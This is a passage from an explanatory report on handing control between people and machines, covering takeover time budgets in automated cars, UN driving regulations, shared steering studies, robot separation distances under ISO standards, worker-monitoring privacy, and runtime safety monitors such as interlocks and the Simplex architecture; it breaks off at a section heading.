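People can overlap these steps or do them out of order. A driver may grab the wheel before looking up, or brake before working out what triggered the takeover request.

### A hand on the wheel

Researchers must choose when a takeover counts as complete. Some choose the moment the driver touches the wheel or presses a button. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and chose the first deliberate input instead. Experimenters usually define this as turning the wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal beyond 10%. The reviewers chose it because the time people need to get their hands and feet into position hardly varies between situations, perhaps because it is mostly reflex. But the driver has not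 yet stabilised the car at the first deliberate input, so a driver can have a short takeover time and still crash.

Feng (2026) argues in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* that looking at the road, understanding it, intending to act and being able to control the car develop at different rates. Feng imagines a car that asks its driver to pause a film and look ahead at some roadworks. The driver glances up and says, "I'm ready." The glance may mean the driver has understood the scene or is only doing as asked, and the reply may just express confidence in the car.

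In a simulator experiment for the doctoral thesis *Adaptive Takeover Time Budgets in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Liang (2026) found that drivers with better situation awareness were quicker to press the button to resume control. How well they then drove depended more on their spare capacity, the margin between what a driver can do and what the task demands.

On real roads, danger can keep growing after the driver has taken control. Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers of partially automated cars for *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*. They examined 6,206 in which the driver was staying in lane or following another car. In 2,031 of these, the car was still closing on the one ahead when the automation switched off.

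Wang and Zhou measured danger by time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. A car 30 metres behind another and closing at 5 metres a second has a time to collision of six seconds. In 78.5% of the 2,031 cases, the lowest value in the five seconds after the switch to manual control was lower than the lowest in the five seconds before it. When the driver braked, the average low point came about 1.2 seconds after the switch.

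Some of this would happen whether a person or a computer had control. If the driver in the example takes a second to start braking, the gap shrinks to 25 metres and the time to collision to five seconds. The data therefore do not show whether handing over made things worse, or what the automation would have done if left on. But these drivers were supposed to be watching the road, and a driver looking up from a film would probably take longer to stop the gap from closing.

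### How long people take

The best-known summary of takeover times, a 2019 meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues, covered 520 cases from 129 studies. The average was 2.72 seconds, but the averages in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Liang and colleagues compare this with 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers testing automated cars in California. Those takeovers averaged 1.14 seconds, and the averages for individual manufacturers ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Test drivers were presumably watching the road, so their times are a poor guide to how fast a driver who is reading would take over.

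People also take longer to resume control when nothing is urgent. Wang and Zhou cite a 2017 experiment by Eriksson and Stanton in which non-critical takeovers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds.

Liang and colleagues found 23 factors that influence takeover time, some related to the demands of the situation and others to the driver's capability. In one experiment, young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds on average to take over in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic. In another, drivers watching a video took 2.42 seconds to respond to a visual alert and 1.97 seconds when it came with a sound.

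Experiments have produced conflicting evidence on whether age affects how quickly drivers take back control. In one, older drivers who were reading took 4.33 seconds, compared with 3.61 seconds for younger drivers, but another found no significant difference. Takeover experiments tend to differ in several ways at once, so it is hard to tell which factor caused a difference in their results.

### Too little time and too much

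Many experiments give distracted drivers seven seconds to take back control. Liang and colleagues tabulate examples in which researchers tested times from 2 to 60 seconds and recommended between 5 and 15. With too little time, drivers tend to overreact, and some crash.

The case against giving drivers too much time is weaker. A driver who gets a request long before any problem is visible may take it for a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues describe an inverted U, in which outcomes improve as the time budget grows beyond the takeover time and then decline. However, they sketched this curve from their reading of the literature rather than fitting it to data. Their "outcomes" also include comfort and efficiency, and they expect safety to remain high beyond the peak. In one experiment, elderly drivers preferred a budget of 45 seconds to 15 seconds. A designer who is unsure should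 therefore allow more time and give the reason for an early request, such as "roadworks in two kilometres".

The review recommends setting the budget for each takeover by a simple sum:

time budget = predicted takeover time + takeover buffer

The buffer is the time left to complete the manoeuvre after the driver's first deliberate input. In the studies with usable figures, takeover time averaged 2.65 seconds and the buffer in the recommended budgets averaged 6.00 seconds, so the buffer makes up most of the budget.

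People who have more time to take over tend to use some of it before acting, so only part of the extra time is left as a buffer. In a 2013 experiment, drivers took 2.10 seconds to act when they had five seconds and 2.89 seconds when they had seven. The two extra seconds lengthened the buffer by only 1.2 seconds.

### An experiment with a seven-second budget

For the thesis, Liang put 57 people aged 18 to 72 in a driving simulator at Delft University of Technology. They drove nine scenarios, which combined three traffic densities (0, 10 or 20 vehicles per kilometre) with three versions of a memory task. In the hardest version, they had to remember items from two places back in a sequence. Each time, they had seven seconds to take over and change lanes.

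Nobody crashed, but in denser traffic the drivers braked harder, steered more sharply, came closer to a collision and felt at greater risk. Harder memory tasks also brought them closer to a collision, but had no significant effect on how hard they braked or how sharply they steered.

Every driver had a budget of seven seconds, and those who took over within two seconds, leaving a buffer of five or six, did best. Liang suggests that this range may be optimal, but these drivers may have done well because they were skilled or the scenario was easy. The experiment cannot separate the benefit of having more time from the benefit of being quick, or show whether a buffer of eight seconds would have been better still.

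Liang also asked the drivers how much time they would have liked. A straight line fitted the median answers well:

preferred budget = 0.86 × takeover time + 6.14 seconds

By this formula, a driver who takes two seconds to respond would want a time budget of 7.9 seconds, and one who takes five would want 10.4. Everyone had managed safely with seven, so some of the extra time was for comfort.

### Why the average misleads

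Most people take over fairly quickly, but a few take far longer than the average, and they are the ones most likely to run out of time. The older drivers who were reading show how much this matters. Their times had a mean of 4.33 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.84. Suppose the times follow a lognormal distribution, a common choice for skewed data, in which the logarithms of the times form a bell curve. The spread σ and centre μ of that curve are

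σ² = ln(1 + (1.84/4.33)²) and μ = ln(4.33) − σ²/2

which gives σ ≈ 0.41 and μ ≈ 1.38. The time that only one driver in twenty exceeds is e^(μ + 1.645σ), or 7.8 seconds. One in a hundred would exceed 10.3 seconds. With a seven-second budget, about one in twelve would reach the roadworks without having made a deliberate input, although the average driver would have had 2.7 seconds to spare.

The driver still needs time to complete the manoeuvre. In a 2021 experiment that compared buffers of three to six seconds, four seconds was the shortest that kept collisions within the researchers' limit. Adding four seconds to 7.8 seconds gives a budget of 11.8 seconds, which still leaves one driver in twenty with too little time. Bridges and colleagues' rule for chemical plants is stricter and allows only half the available time, so a driver with a ten-second budget would have to finish the whole manoeuvre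 in five.

### Ten seconds at 130 km/h

A car at 130 km/h travels about 361 metres in ten seconds. To give the driver ten seconds to take over, the car must identify the limit of its automation at least 361 metres ahead. A map can show a motorway exit or planned roadworks from much further away, but the car's cameras and radar cannot reliably detect a stationary vehicle hidden beyond a bend. Liang's thesis covers only limits that the car can predict and leaves sudden ones to automatic manoeuvres.

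The table compares the distances that different responses need at 130 km/h. A gentle stop here means braking at 3 metres per second squared.

| Response | Distance needed |
|---|---|
| Gentle stop, begun at once | 217 m |
| Ten-second request, with the driver taking over in time | 361 m |
| Request with a budget of 11.8 seconds | 426 m |
| Ten-second request at full speed, then a gentle stop if nobody responds | 578 m |
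| The same, but slowing at 1 metre per second squared during the request | 425 m |

The car can stop for an obstacle in much less distance than it travels while waiting for the driver to take over. A takeover request therefore cannot protect against a sudden obstacle, and the car must be able to brake or steer round it unaided. The table also shows that slowing down while waiting shortens the distance travelled by 153 metres if nobody responds.

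Suppose drivers need longer than the time allowed in one takeover request out of twenty. If 100,000 cars each make 50 requests a year, drivers will be late for 250,000 of the five million requests. Without a fallback state, the car would reach its limit with nobody in control in each of those cases. If the cars can stop by themselves and one stop in 10,000 leads to a crash, there would be 25 crashes a year. These figures are invented, but they show why a high success rate among drivers does not remove the need for a good fallback.

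The late responses may also come mostly from a few people. If the same 5% of drivers are slow every time, they will miss nearly every request, and a successful trial with typical drivers will be a poor guide to their risk.

### What international rules require

The main international standard for cars that keep themselves in lane is *UN Regulation No. 157*, from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). An amended version came into force in January 2023. It raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h and added provisions on lane changes and on the manoeuvre that brings the car to a low-risk state (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R157*, 2022).

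UNECE explains that when the system asks the driver to take over, the car must automatically suspend any on-board display the driver is using for something other than driving. This removes one distraction, but not a book or a phone in the driver's hand.

In June 2026 a UN forum approved broader rules, which UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. According to the law firm Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, the two instruments, Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185, also cover Level 3 and require a system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. In its notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the countries concerned six months to object, so the regulation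 will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

The new UN rules for automated driving systems treat systems that need a "fallback user" separately from those that do not. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by a vehicle-security company, explains that a system with a fallback user must verify that the user is ready before it transfers control. If the user does not respond, the car must bring itself to a fallback state called a "mitigated risk condition".

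The rules leave much of the detail to the carmaker. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the draft global regulation sets no quantitative performance requirements. UN meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describe both drafts as relying more on the company's safety management, its written safety case and monitoring of cars in service than on pass/fail tests. A carmaker will therefore have to show that its time budget is long enough, and may need evidence about the customers who are slowest to take over.

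Verifying that a driver is ready to take over will be harder than it sounds. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier evidence that having hands on the wheel and eyes on the road correlates only weakly with a safe takeover. These are also the easiest signs for a car to measure.

Liang cites Mercedes-Benz as a carmaker with conditional automation on the road and says it gives drivers ten seconds to resume control. Countries that apply Regulation No. 157 have been able to approve such systems for motorway speeds for almost four years.

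### Three designs

A fixed time budget is the simplest design. Drivers can learn what to expect, and a regulator can check it with a stopwatch. But ten seconds is more than most drivers need and too little for a few, and the car gives a driver who is already watching the road the same time as one absorbed in a film.

An adaptive time budget gives more time to drivers who are likely to need it. Liang proposes adding 6.35 seconds to the predicted takeover time if the prediction is three seconds or less, and 5.30 seconds if it is longer. A real system would need a smoother rule, because a driver with a predicted time of 2.9 seconds would get 9.25 seconds, while a slower driver with a predicted time of 3.1 seconds would get only 8.40. The thesis is also inconsistent about the threshold, which its concluding chapter puts at two seconds.

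Liang's rule matched the drivers' stated preferences better than a fixed budget of seven seconds did, with an average error 13% smaller. However, the drivers generally wanted more than seven seconds, so a fixed budget of nine might also have come closer than seven. No driver in the experiment experienced an adaptive budget.

Takeover time is also hard to predict. Liang's best model had a typical error of 1.1 seconds. A model that used only the driver's characteristics, such as age and experience, had an error of 1.3 seconds, so measuring awareness and spare capacity reduced the error by about 0.2 seconds. Some of those measurements, such as how soon the driver first checks the side mirrors, can be made only after the takeover request, which is too late to decide how much time to give the driver.

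Sun and colleagues predict how well a person will drive in the first seconds after a handover. Their model represents the driver's errors in judging distance, sensitivity to approaching objects and delay in acting, and it updates its estimates as the driver steers and brakes. In a study with 41 people, it predicted more of the hazardous takeovers than a version that did not update, and predicted them earlier. The model could help determine when a car should correct a driver's mistakes, but it cannot be used beforehand to determine how early the car should ask the driver to take over.

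For now, adapting to the driver seems most useful well before the car asks the driver to take over. If attention monitoring suggests the driver is drowsy, the car can slow down, ask earlier or plan to leave the motorway. Asking the driver questions might reveal more, but Feng points out that a question can take up attention the driver needs for the manoeuvre. An adaptive time budget also doesn't give the car earlier warning of a hazard. If the warning comes 361 metres before the roadworks, the car can give a driver who responds slowly more than ten seconds only by slowing down.

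In the third design, the car can reach a fallback state unaided. It may still request that the driver take over, because continuing the journey is better than stopping, but safety does not depend on the driver responding. This design best suits drivers who are slowest to respond, including those who have fallen asleep or become ill. It is also the hardest to build, because the fallback has to work despite the fault that led to the request. For example, if the forward camera has failed, the car needs another way to detect what is ahead while it stops.

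A car could combine these designs by asking the driver to take over as early as its information allows, slowing down while it waits, and starting its fallback manoeuvre while there is still enough distance to complete it. Where a safe fallback state exists, this is better than looking for one time budget that suits every driver. A late response would then cause a delay and perhaps an unnecessary stop, which may still need remote assistance to resolve.

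### When stopping is dangerous

A stopped car is in a fallback state only if it is in a suitable place. A car stopped in a motorway lane is the kind of obstacle that the two BlueCruise cars hit. Stopping on a railway crossing or in a smoke-filled tunnel may put the occupants in more danger than driving on. The hard shoulder is usually better than a traffic lane, but the car may have to cross other lanes with a damaged sensor to reach it.

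The designer therefore needs to rank the car's fallback options. A car with a minor fault might continue slowly to the next exit, while one with a more serious fault might pull onto the shoulder. Stopping in lane would be the last resort, for a car that can no longer steer reliably. The request to the driver should come early enough to leave the better options open, since a car travelling at 130 km/h may pass the exit if it waits ten seconds for a response.

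Regulators may find it hard to learn how often cars stop in unsafe places. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal the engineering society submitted in April, observed that the UN text did not require a report when a car reached its mitigated risk condition in an unsafe location or came into conflict with other traffic on the way. The text did not define an unsafe location either. A company could therefore count a stop in a fast lane as a success unless another reporting rule applied. Also in April, UN experts recommended leaving out an explanation of how cars with and without a fallback user would reach a mitigated risk condition. They had not fully explored the differences, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

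The same problem arises with other machines on different timescales. A distillation column that has shut down can often be left for hours, although restarting it also carries risks. A ship that stops its engines near rocks may drift onto them. An aircraft cannot stop in flight, so either its fallback has to include flying to an airport and landing, or someone on board has to be ready to take over, even if that is a pilot woken from rest.

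## Person and machine acting at the same time

Under shared control, the person and the machine act on the same task at the same time. The person is therefore already involved when something goes wrong, whereas a takeover hands them the whole task at once. But the designer has to decide what the system does when their inputs conflict.

### Blending two commands

In the simplest form of shared control, software mixes the two commands:

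u = αu_h + (1 − α)u_m

Here *u_h* is the human's command, *u_m* is the machine's, *u* is the command the equipment receives and *α* is the human's share of control, from 0 (none) to 1 (full). Suppose someone is steering a delivery robot along a pavement by remote control. The best direction is 6° to the left, which the machine correctly chooses, but the person steers 10° to the left. With α = 0.5 the robot goes 8° to the left. Blending has halved the person's error, and it would also halve an error by the machine.

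Blending fails when a bad option lies between two good ones. Suppose a litter bin stands 10 metres ahead, and the centre of the robot has to pass at least a metre from the centre of the bin. The person steers 10° left and the machine 10° right. Either command alone would take the robot safely past, but their average is straight ahead, into the bin. Giving the person a larger share may not help. With α = 0.7, the robot goes 4° left and still hits the bin, as it would with any share between about 0.21 and 0.79. A system that shifts control gradually between them could pass through this range just as the robot reaches the bin.

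Averaging the person's command with the machine's is safe only if every command between them is also safe. This is often true of speed, but not of direction when there is an obstacle ahead. The machine can instead infer which side of the obstacle the person has chosen and plan a path on that side, though this inference may be wrong. The designer can also give either the person or the machine priority, but then control is not shared while their commands conflict.

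Blending can also confuse the person. Someone who steers left and sees the robot go straight cannot tell whether the machine counteracted the command or a wheel slipped.

### Two forces on one steering wheel

Haptic shared control, which works through touch, makes disagreement between driver and machine easier to notice. The driver and a motor both apply torque to the same steering wheel, and the wheel responds to the sum. If they apply equal torque in opposite directions to avoid an obstacle, the car goes straight into it. But the driver feels the resistance at once and can push harder. The designer therefore has to choose how strong to make the motor, because a weak one is easy to overpower but gives little help to a driver who is drifting out of the lane.

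The main alternative is traded control, in which either the driver or the automation has full authority at any moment. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in a driving simulator. The 24 participants, aged 23 to 36, were students and researchers at Delft University of Technology. Wearing a virtual-reality headset, they steered along 1.4 km of two-way rural road at a fixed 50 km/h, overtaking nine slower vehicles and avoiding oncoming traffic.

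Each participant drove once by hand, four times with haptic shared control and four times with traded control. Under traded control, the automation stopped steering when the driver applied more than 0.2 newton metres of torque, and gradually resumed once the driver had stayed below that level for a second. On every automated drive, the automation at some point steered towards a motorcycle without warning, and the car would hit it unless the driver intervened.

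| Measure | Haptic shared control compared with traded control | p |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction time after the failure | 1.33 standard deviations shorter | < 0.001 |
| Shortest time to collision with the motorcycle | 0.35 standard deviations longer | 0.03 |
| Greatest torque the driver applied | 0.57 standard deviations lower | < 0.001 |
| Number of interventions | 1.37 standard deviations higher | < 0.001 |
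| Opposing torque between driver and automation | No significant difference | 0.42 |

These results favour shared control, but the large differences in reaction time and interventions are partly due to George and colleagues defining an intervention differently for each type of control. They counted one under shared control whenever the driver and the automation began to push against each other, and under traded control when the driver's torque switched the automation off. Time to collision had the same definition in both, so it is the fairest comparison of safety. It is also the least certain of the four significant results, and a p-value of 0.03 is not strong evidence when a study makes eight such comparisons.

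Participants also rated shared control higher than traded control for having sufficient control, understanding the car, working together with it, safety and trust. Some complained that traded control used more invasive forces and that readjusting after an abrupt takeover took effort. Participants felt about equally responsible under both, although one driver felt less responsible when the shared steering seemed to force a move, and another when traded control left them nothing to do.

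Drivers' sense of control is poor evidence of how much control they actually have. Those who reacted more slowly to the failure tended to report more control, the opposite of what George and colleagues had predicted. Drivers also felt that the car understood them better when there was less opposing torque, although it was following a pre-recorded path and could not adapt to them. A carmaker could therefore tune the steering to improve customers' ratings without making drivers any better at catching failures.

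The participants knew that the automation might fail, and it failed on every automated drive, so the experiment cannot show whether shared control would keep a driver alert after months without a failure. Its traded control also lacked the audible warnings that a commercial system might have. George and colleagues present the results as a trial of their evaluation method. They did not test cases in which the automation was right and the driver wrong. Light steering lets a driver easily overpower the motor whether or not it is correct, so it may lead drivers to make more harmful interventions as well as catch more errors.

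### Giving the person a different kind of command

A person and a machine can act at the same time without competing for the same steering command. In *AURA* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2026), a system for robots on city pavements, the AI steers and the person occasionally gives an instruction. The operator can type a phrase such as "slow down", draw a rough path on the live video, or draw an arrow for speed and direction. For example, the operator could decide which side of a litter bin to pass by drawing a path, and the AI would only have to follow it. The rest of the time, the robot follows sparse GPS points by itself.

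Ma and colleagues tested the system on 16 pavement routes totalling about 2.8 km. A person operated the robot for 1.73% of the time, compared with 9.74% to 16.9% for three other navigation systems. The operator had much less work to do, but the robot did not drive much better by itself. Its driving was valid for 89.3% of the time it was autonomous, compared with 89.0% for the best of the other systems.

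The figures for emergency interventions are harder to interpret. The paper reports 17 per 100 metres for AURA and 43 for the next best system. Taken literally, AURA's figure means one intervention about every six metres, or every six seconds at a walking speed of 1 metre per second. If interventions took up 1.73% of the time, each would last about a tenth of a second, so the measure probably does not count separate human actions.

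Ma and colleagues also report that giving high-level instructions reduced the frequency of takeovers by more than 44%, but the time under human control by only 9.9%. They tested this on recorded video, where a software module judged when a person would have needed to step in, and they assumed that each takeover lasted two seconds. Neither test measured how much attention the operator needed, and someone who operates a robot for 1.73% of the time may still have to watch it the rest of the time.

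### How far a person must stay from a robot

In a factory, a person and a robot may share a workspace without sharing any controls. Engineers have two main ways to protect the person. With power and force limiting, the robot may touch someone, but the contact must stay within limits set for each part of the body. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) describes how the limit on collision energy becomes a limit on the robot's speed. With speed and separation monitoring, the robot must slow down or stop before the person can reach it.

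The second method needs a protective separation distance, which ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for collaborative robots, defines as

S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

The example below assumes that a person walks towards the robot at *v_h* = 1.6 metres per second while the robot moves towards the person at *v_r* = 1 metre per second. The system takes *T_r* = 0.1 seconds to react, and the robot then takes *T_s* = 0.3 seconds to stop.

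| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| S_h | Distance the person covers while the robot reacts and stops, v_h(T_r + T_s) | 0.64 m |
| S_r | Distance the robot covers before it starts to brake, v_rT_r | 0.10 m |
| S_s | Distance the robot covers while braking | 0.15 m |
| C | Distance a body part can enter the monitored area before the sensor detects it | 0.10 m |
| Z_d | Uncertainty in the person's measured position | 0.06 m |
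| Z_r | Uncertainty in the robot's position | 0.04 m |
| S_p | Total | 1.09 m |

The current standard for robot cells, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), includes most of the 2016 specification and has a mandatory annex on this distance. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2025 revision as refining the calculation. The sum above explains the method, but a designer should take the exact terms and values from the new annex. According to the Slovak edition, ÚNMS SR's *Robotics* (2025), European countries have adopted the standard unchanged and must withdraw conflicting national standards by March 2027.

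The new standard avoids the term "collaborative robot" because whether collaboration is safe depends on the whole application, not just the robot. For example, a robot arm that is harmless carrying a box of tissues may be dangerous carrying a hot metal bolt.

The standard also leaves out the hazards of a robot on a mobile platform. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) explains that walking robots complicate the calculation because they can walk towards the person, which adds to the closing speed, and because their stopping time depends on how they balance and where they are in their stride. The designer has to use the longest stopping time measured.

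### Trading speed for closeness

If the robot in the example always brakes at the same rate, its stopping time rises in proportion to its speed and its braking distance rises with the square of its speed.

| Robot speed | Protective distance | Floor area within that distance | Time to move 1 metre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.69 m | 1.5 m² | 2.0 s |
| 1.0 m/s | 1.09 m | 3.7 m² | 1.0 s |
| 1.5 m/s | 1.57 m | 7.7 m² | 0.67 s |
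| 2.0 m/s | 2.12 m | 14.1 m² | 0.5 s |

Raising a robot's speed from 1 to 2 metres per second saves half a second per metre but nearly quadruples the floor area that people must keep out of. If the robot travels 1,000 metres an hour, the higher speed saves 500 seconds. But if each stop for people walking past delays the robot by 15 seconds, 34 extra stops an hour would cancel the gain.

A controller can also adjust the speed continuously. With *d* for the current distance, *a* for the robot's braking rate and *A* for the sum of C, Z_d and Z_r, the highest safe speed is

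v_max = √(v_h² + (aT_r)² + 2a(d − A)) − aT_r − v_h

For the example robot, which brakes at 3.33 metres per second squared, this gives a speed of 1 metre per second at a distance of 1.09 metres and 0.65 metres per second at 0.8 metres. In *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026), a system that recalculated the distance ten times a second added 11% to production time compared with a robot that never had to slow down for people.

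Many cells instead have a fixed protective field that a laser scanner monitors. Bajrami and colleagues used a camera to record where people walked over several shifts in two working factory cells. They then replayed the recorded movements against several possible fields and looked for the one that lost the least time:

loss = c_s · λ + c_p(1 − v/v_nom)

For each field, *λ* is how often people would have stopped the robot, *v* is the highest speed the field allows and *v_nom* is the robot's normal speed. The factors *c_s* and *c_p* convert stops and slower running into lost time. In one cell the method reduced the protective distance from 1.744 to 1.435 metres. Productivity rose by an average of 9% across the two cells. Bajrami and colleagues acknowledge that two cells are too few to establish a typical gain, but the method uses the actual number of people who walk past each workplace, which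 designers usually have to guess.

The camera had no connection to the robot's safety controls. A safety engineer reviewed each proposed field, and the scanner stopped the robot as before. The calculation still assumed a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second. If the camera missed people, the company might choose a less productive field, but nobody would be in more danger.

### What learned prediction can shorten

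In the example, the person's movement accounts for 0.64 metres of the 1.09-metre protective distance. Software that predicts where someone is going could reduce this, since most people near a robot are not walking straight at it. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) assumes a maximum human speed of 0.8 metres per second because its workspace is small. If a predictor led the designer to use that figure in the example, the protective distance would fall to 0.77 metres. But a person who then walked at 1.6 metres per second would meet the robot before it stopped, because the two would together cover up to 0.89 metres.

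*Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that uses the person's measured acceleration to predict, 500 times a second, how close the person and the robot will come while the robot brakes. In a 15,000-second simulation, a robot with a standard speed limiter completed 41 laps of its task, and one with the new method completed 994. However, the second robot could also swerve around the person, while the first had to stay on its path and wait, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from prediction. Swerving also has risks, such as hitting a fixture or confusing the person, and a version that kept the robot closer to its path reduced the average deviation by 63%.

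The prediction assumes that the person's acceleration stays constant while the robot brakes, with a fixed margin of 0.25 metres to allow for errors. A person standing still has no acceleration to measure. Suppose the robot in the example treated such a person as stationary and came within 0.45 metres of them. If the person then reached out at 2 metres per second, the speed that safety standards assume for a hand, the hand would meet the robot in about 0.15 seconds, while the robot was still moving at more than 0.8 metres per second. Updating the prediction more often would not help, because the robot could not brake in time.

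Learned perception may also lengthen the reaction time, and each extra tenth of a second adds 0.26 metres to the protective distance in the example. Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods*, measured this delay for four kinds of software that locate people in camera images. The delay was longest when the triggering event came just after the camera had taken a picture, because the software then had to repeat most of its processing. Each test ran for 300 seconds, which may be too short to find the worst-case delay that a safety calculation needs.

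Bricher and Müller's system located individual body parts and slowed the robot to a speed at which contact would stay within the force limits. It shortened the work cycle by up to 15% compared with conventional safety equipment, but they describe it as a feasibility study, not a certified safety system. Parma and colleagues report that certified sensors that track people in real time have started to reach the market. These sensors could justify using a person's measured position and speed, but their certification does not cover predictions of where the person will go next.

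The consequences of a wrong prediction depend on how the designer uses it. The company loses a little output if the robot slows early because the software wrongly predicted that someone would approach, but a person may be hurt if the robot comes closer because the software wrongly predicted that they would stay away. Prediction is therefore most useful for planning a path or slowing down sooner. The protective stop is checked separately and still has to allow for the person turning and walking straight at the robot.

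*Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* proposes distinguishing people from other machines that enter the workspace, such as driverless carts, so that the robot need not slow down for both. Mistaking a person for a cart removes the person's protection, while the opposite error wastes time, so the system should treat any unidentified object as a person.

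### What sensors record about workers

A camera that follows people can record when each of them arrives, where they stand and how long they are away, whereas a laser scanner needs to detect only that something is in the way. Bajrami and colleagues could not find a third company willing to test their system, partly because companies were unsure about data protection. Managers were also reluctant to change a safety design that had already passed its acceptance tests, because this would require a new risk assessment.

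Even without images, a record of positions and times identifies a worker if only one person works at the cell on each shift. The same camera can also be put to new uses, and Bajrami and colleagues describe possible extensions that would assess workers' posture and track their gaze. They also suggest processing images inside the device without keeping them. A company could go further and delete individual tracks once it has chosen a protective field.

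Estimating fatigue or mental load requires more intimate data. Pereira and colleagues list heart rate, skin conductance and muscle activity among the signals researchers collect, and note that wearable sensors can hinder normal movement. Such data can benefit the worker. In one factory study, an analysis of recorded video led a company to give the most strenuous tasks to a robot, which reduced ergonomic stress by 13%. That project filmed a single worker and redesigned the workstation afterwards, so it did not need continuous monitoring.

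According to a review that Pereira and colleagues cite, there are not yet reliable methods for measuring mental load across different workplaces. Pereira and colleagues also warn that adapting tasks to physiological data without transparency can make workers distrust the system because they worry about their privacy and their jobs. A worker who expects the readings to affect a performance review has a reason to remove the sensor or hide signs of tiredness, which makes the data less useful for safety. If software slows a robot because it estimates that someone is tired, that person should be able to see and correct the estimate, and the company should not use it to decide pay or shifts.

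## Limiting what the AI can do

A car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) is 60 metres from a stationary lorry. If it brakes at 5 metres per second squared, it needs 40 metres to stop. That leaves 20 metres, or one second, to start braking. Drivers in takeover experiments needed 2.72 seconds on average, so a driver who first had to look up and notice that the AI had not detected the lorry would probably hit it. Power grid operators have even less time, because the grid may have to respond within milliseconds.

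Designers cannot count on removing every such mistake beforehand. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), complete verification of realistic learned systems is still not feasible, so limits enforced while the system runs are a practical addition to testing.

### Interlocks

The simplest limit is an interlock. On the distillation column, a float switch could cut the power to the feed valve when the level gets too high, and a spring would close the valve. The switch works the same way whether the AI, an operator or a faulty sensor made the level rise, and an engineer can test it by lifting the float.

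But an interlock usually stops production, and it protects only against hazards its designer thought of. It also cannot make up for an AI that keeps pushing the plant to its limit. Suppose the interlock fails one time in a hundred. If the level reaches the limit once in ten years, an accident will happen about once in 1,000 years. If a learned controller saves steam by running close to the limit and reaches it once a month, an accident will happen about once in eight years with the same interlock.

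AI can also reduce how often an interlock has to act. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) presents a warning system for filling ships with compressed hydrogen, which can burn once it makes up 4% of the air. At that concentration, an automatic emergency shutdown closes the valves and stops the pumps. The AI estimates the size of a leak from early sensor readings and forecasts where the gas will build up, so that operators can act before the shutdown is triggered.

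On measured releases in an open-ended channel, the forecast concentration was off by an average of about 0.018, or 1.8% of the air, which is nearly half the 4% limit. An error that large may be acceptable in an early warning but not in the trigger for a shutdown, and Flehmig and colleagues leave that trigger to conventional logic. However, the AI and the shutdown use the same sensors in their design, so a sensor that reads too low could give the operators a reassuring forecast and also prevent the shutdown.

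### Switching to a simpler controller

The Simplex architecture can keep the equipment running under a different controller when the AI becomes unsafe. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes its parts: a high-performance main controller that nobody has fully verified, a backup controller, and a monitor that watches for violations of the safety limits and triggers the switch. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the rule for a monitor that looks one step ahead:

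u = u_AI if the predicted next state is in the safe set, and u = u_backup otherwise

The safe set must contain only states from which the backup can keep the system safe. A car moving at 20 metres per second towards a lorry one metre away has not hit anything yet, but no backup can prevent the collision.

Suppose the backup is emergency braking at 5 metres per second squared and the monitor checks every tenth of a second. At a gap of 60 metres, the monitor lets the AI hold the car's speed. At 41 metres, holding speed until the next check would reduce the gap to 39 metres, too short to stop in. The monitor therefore switches to the backup, and the car stops a metre short of the lorry.

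The larger the safe set engineers can certify, the more freedom the AI can have. If they could certify the backup only for braking at 3 metres per second squared, the switch would have to come at about 67 metres, even when conditions allowed much harder braking. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, addressed this by giving a mobile robot several backup controllers and calculating the safe region for the current conditions as it ran. The system stayed safe when they injected faults, and it also protected a robot whose main controller had learned by imitating examples.

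Engineers have traditionally had to prove in advance that the backup is safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) showed that checks during operation can replace that proof. Before passing on a command from the AI, the monitor predicts what would happen if the command ran for one step and the backup then took over. If the whole sequence is safe, the command goes through and the system stores the backup's plan. If not, the system carries out the last plan it stored. In one case study, this prevented collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft under neural-network control, although the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands. The guarantee depends on correct predictions, including of what everyone else nearby will do.

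### Filters that change a command as little as possible

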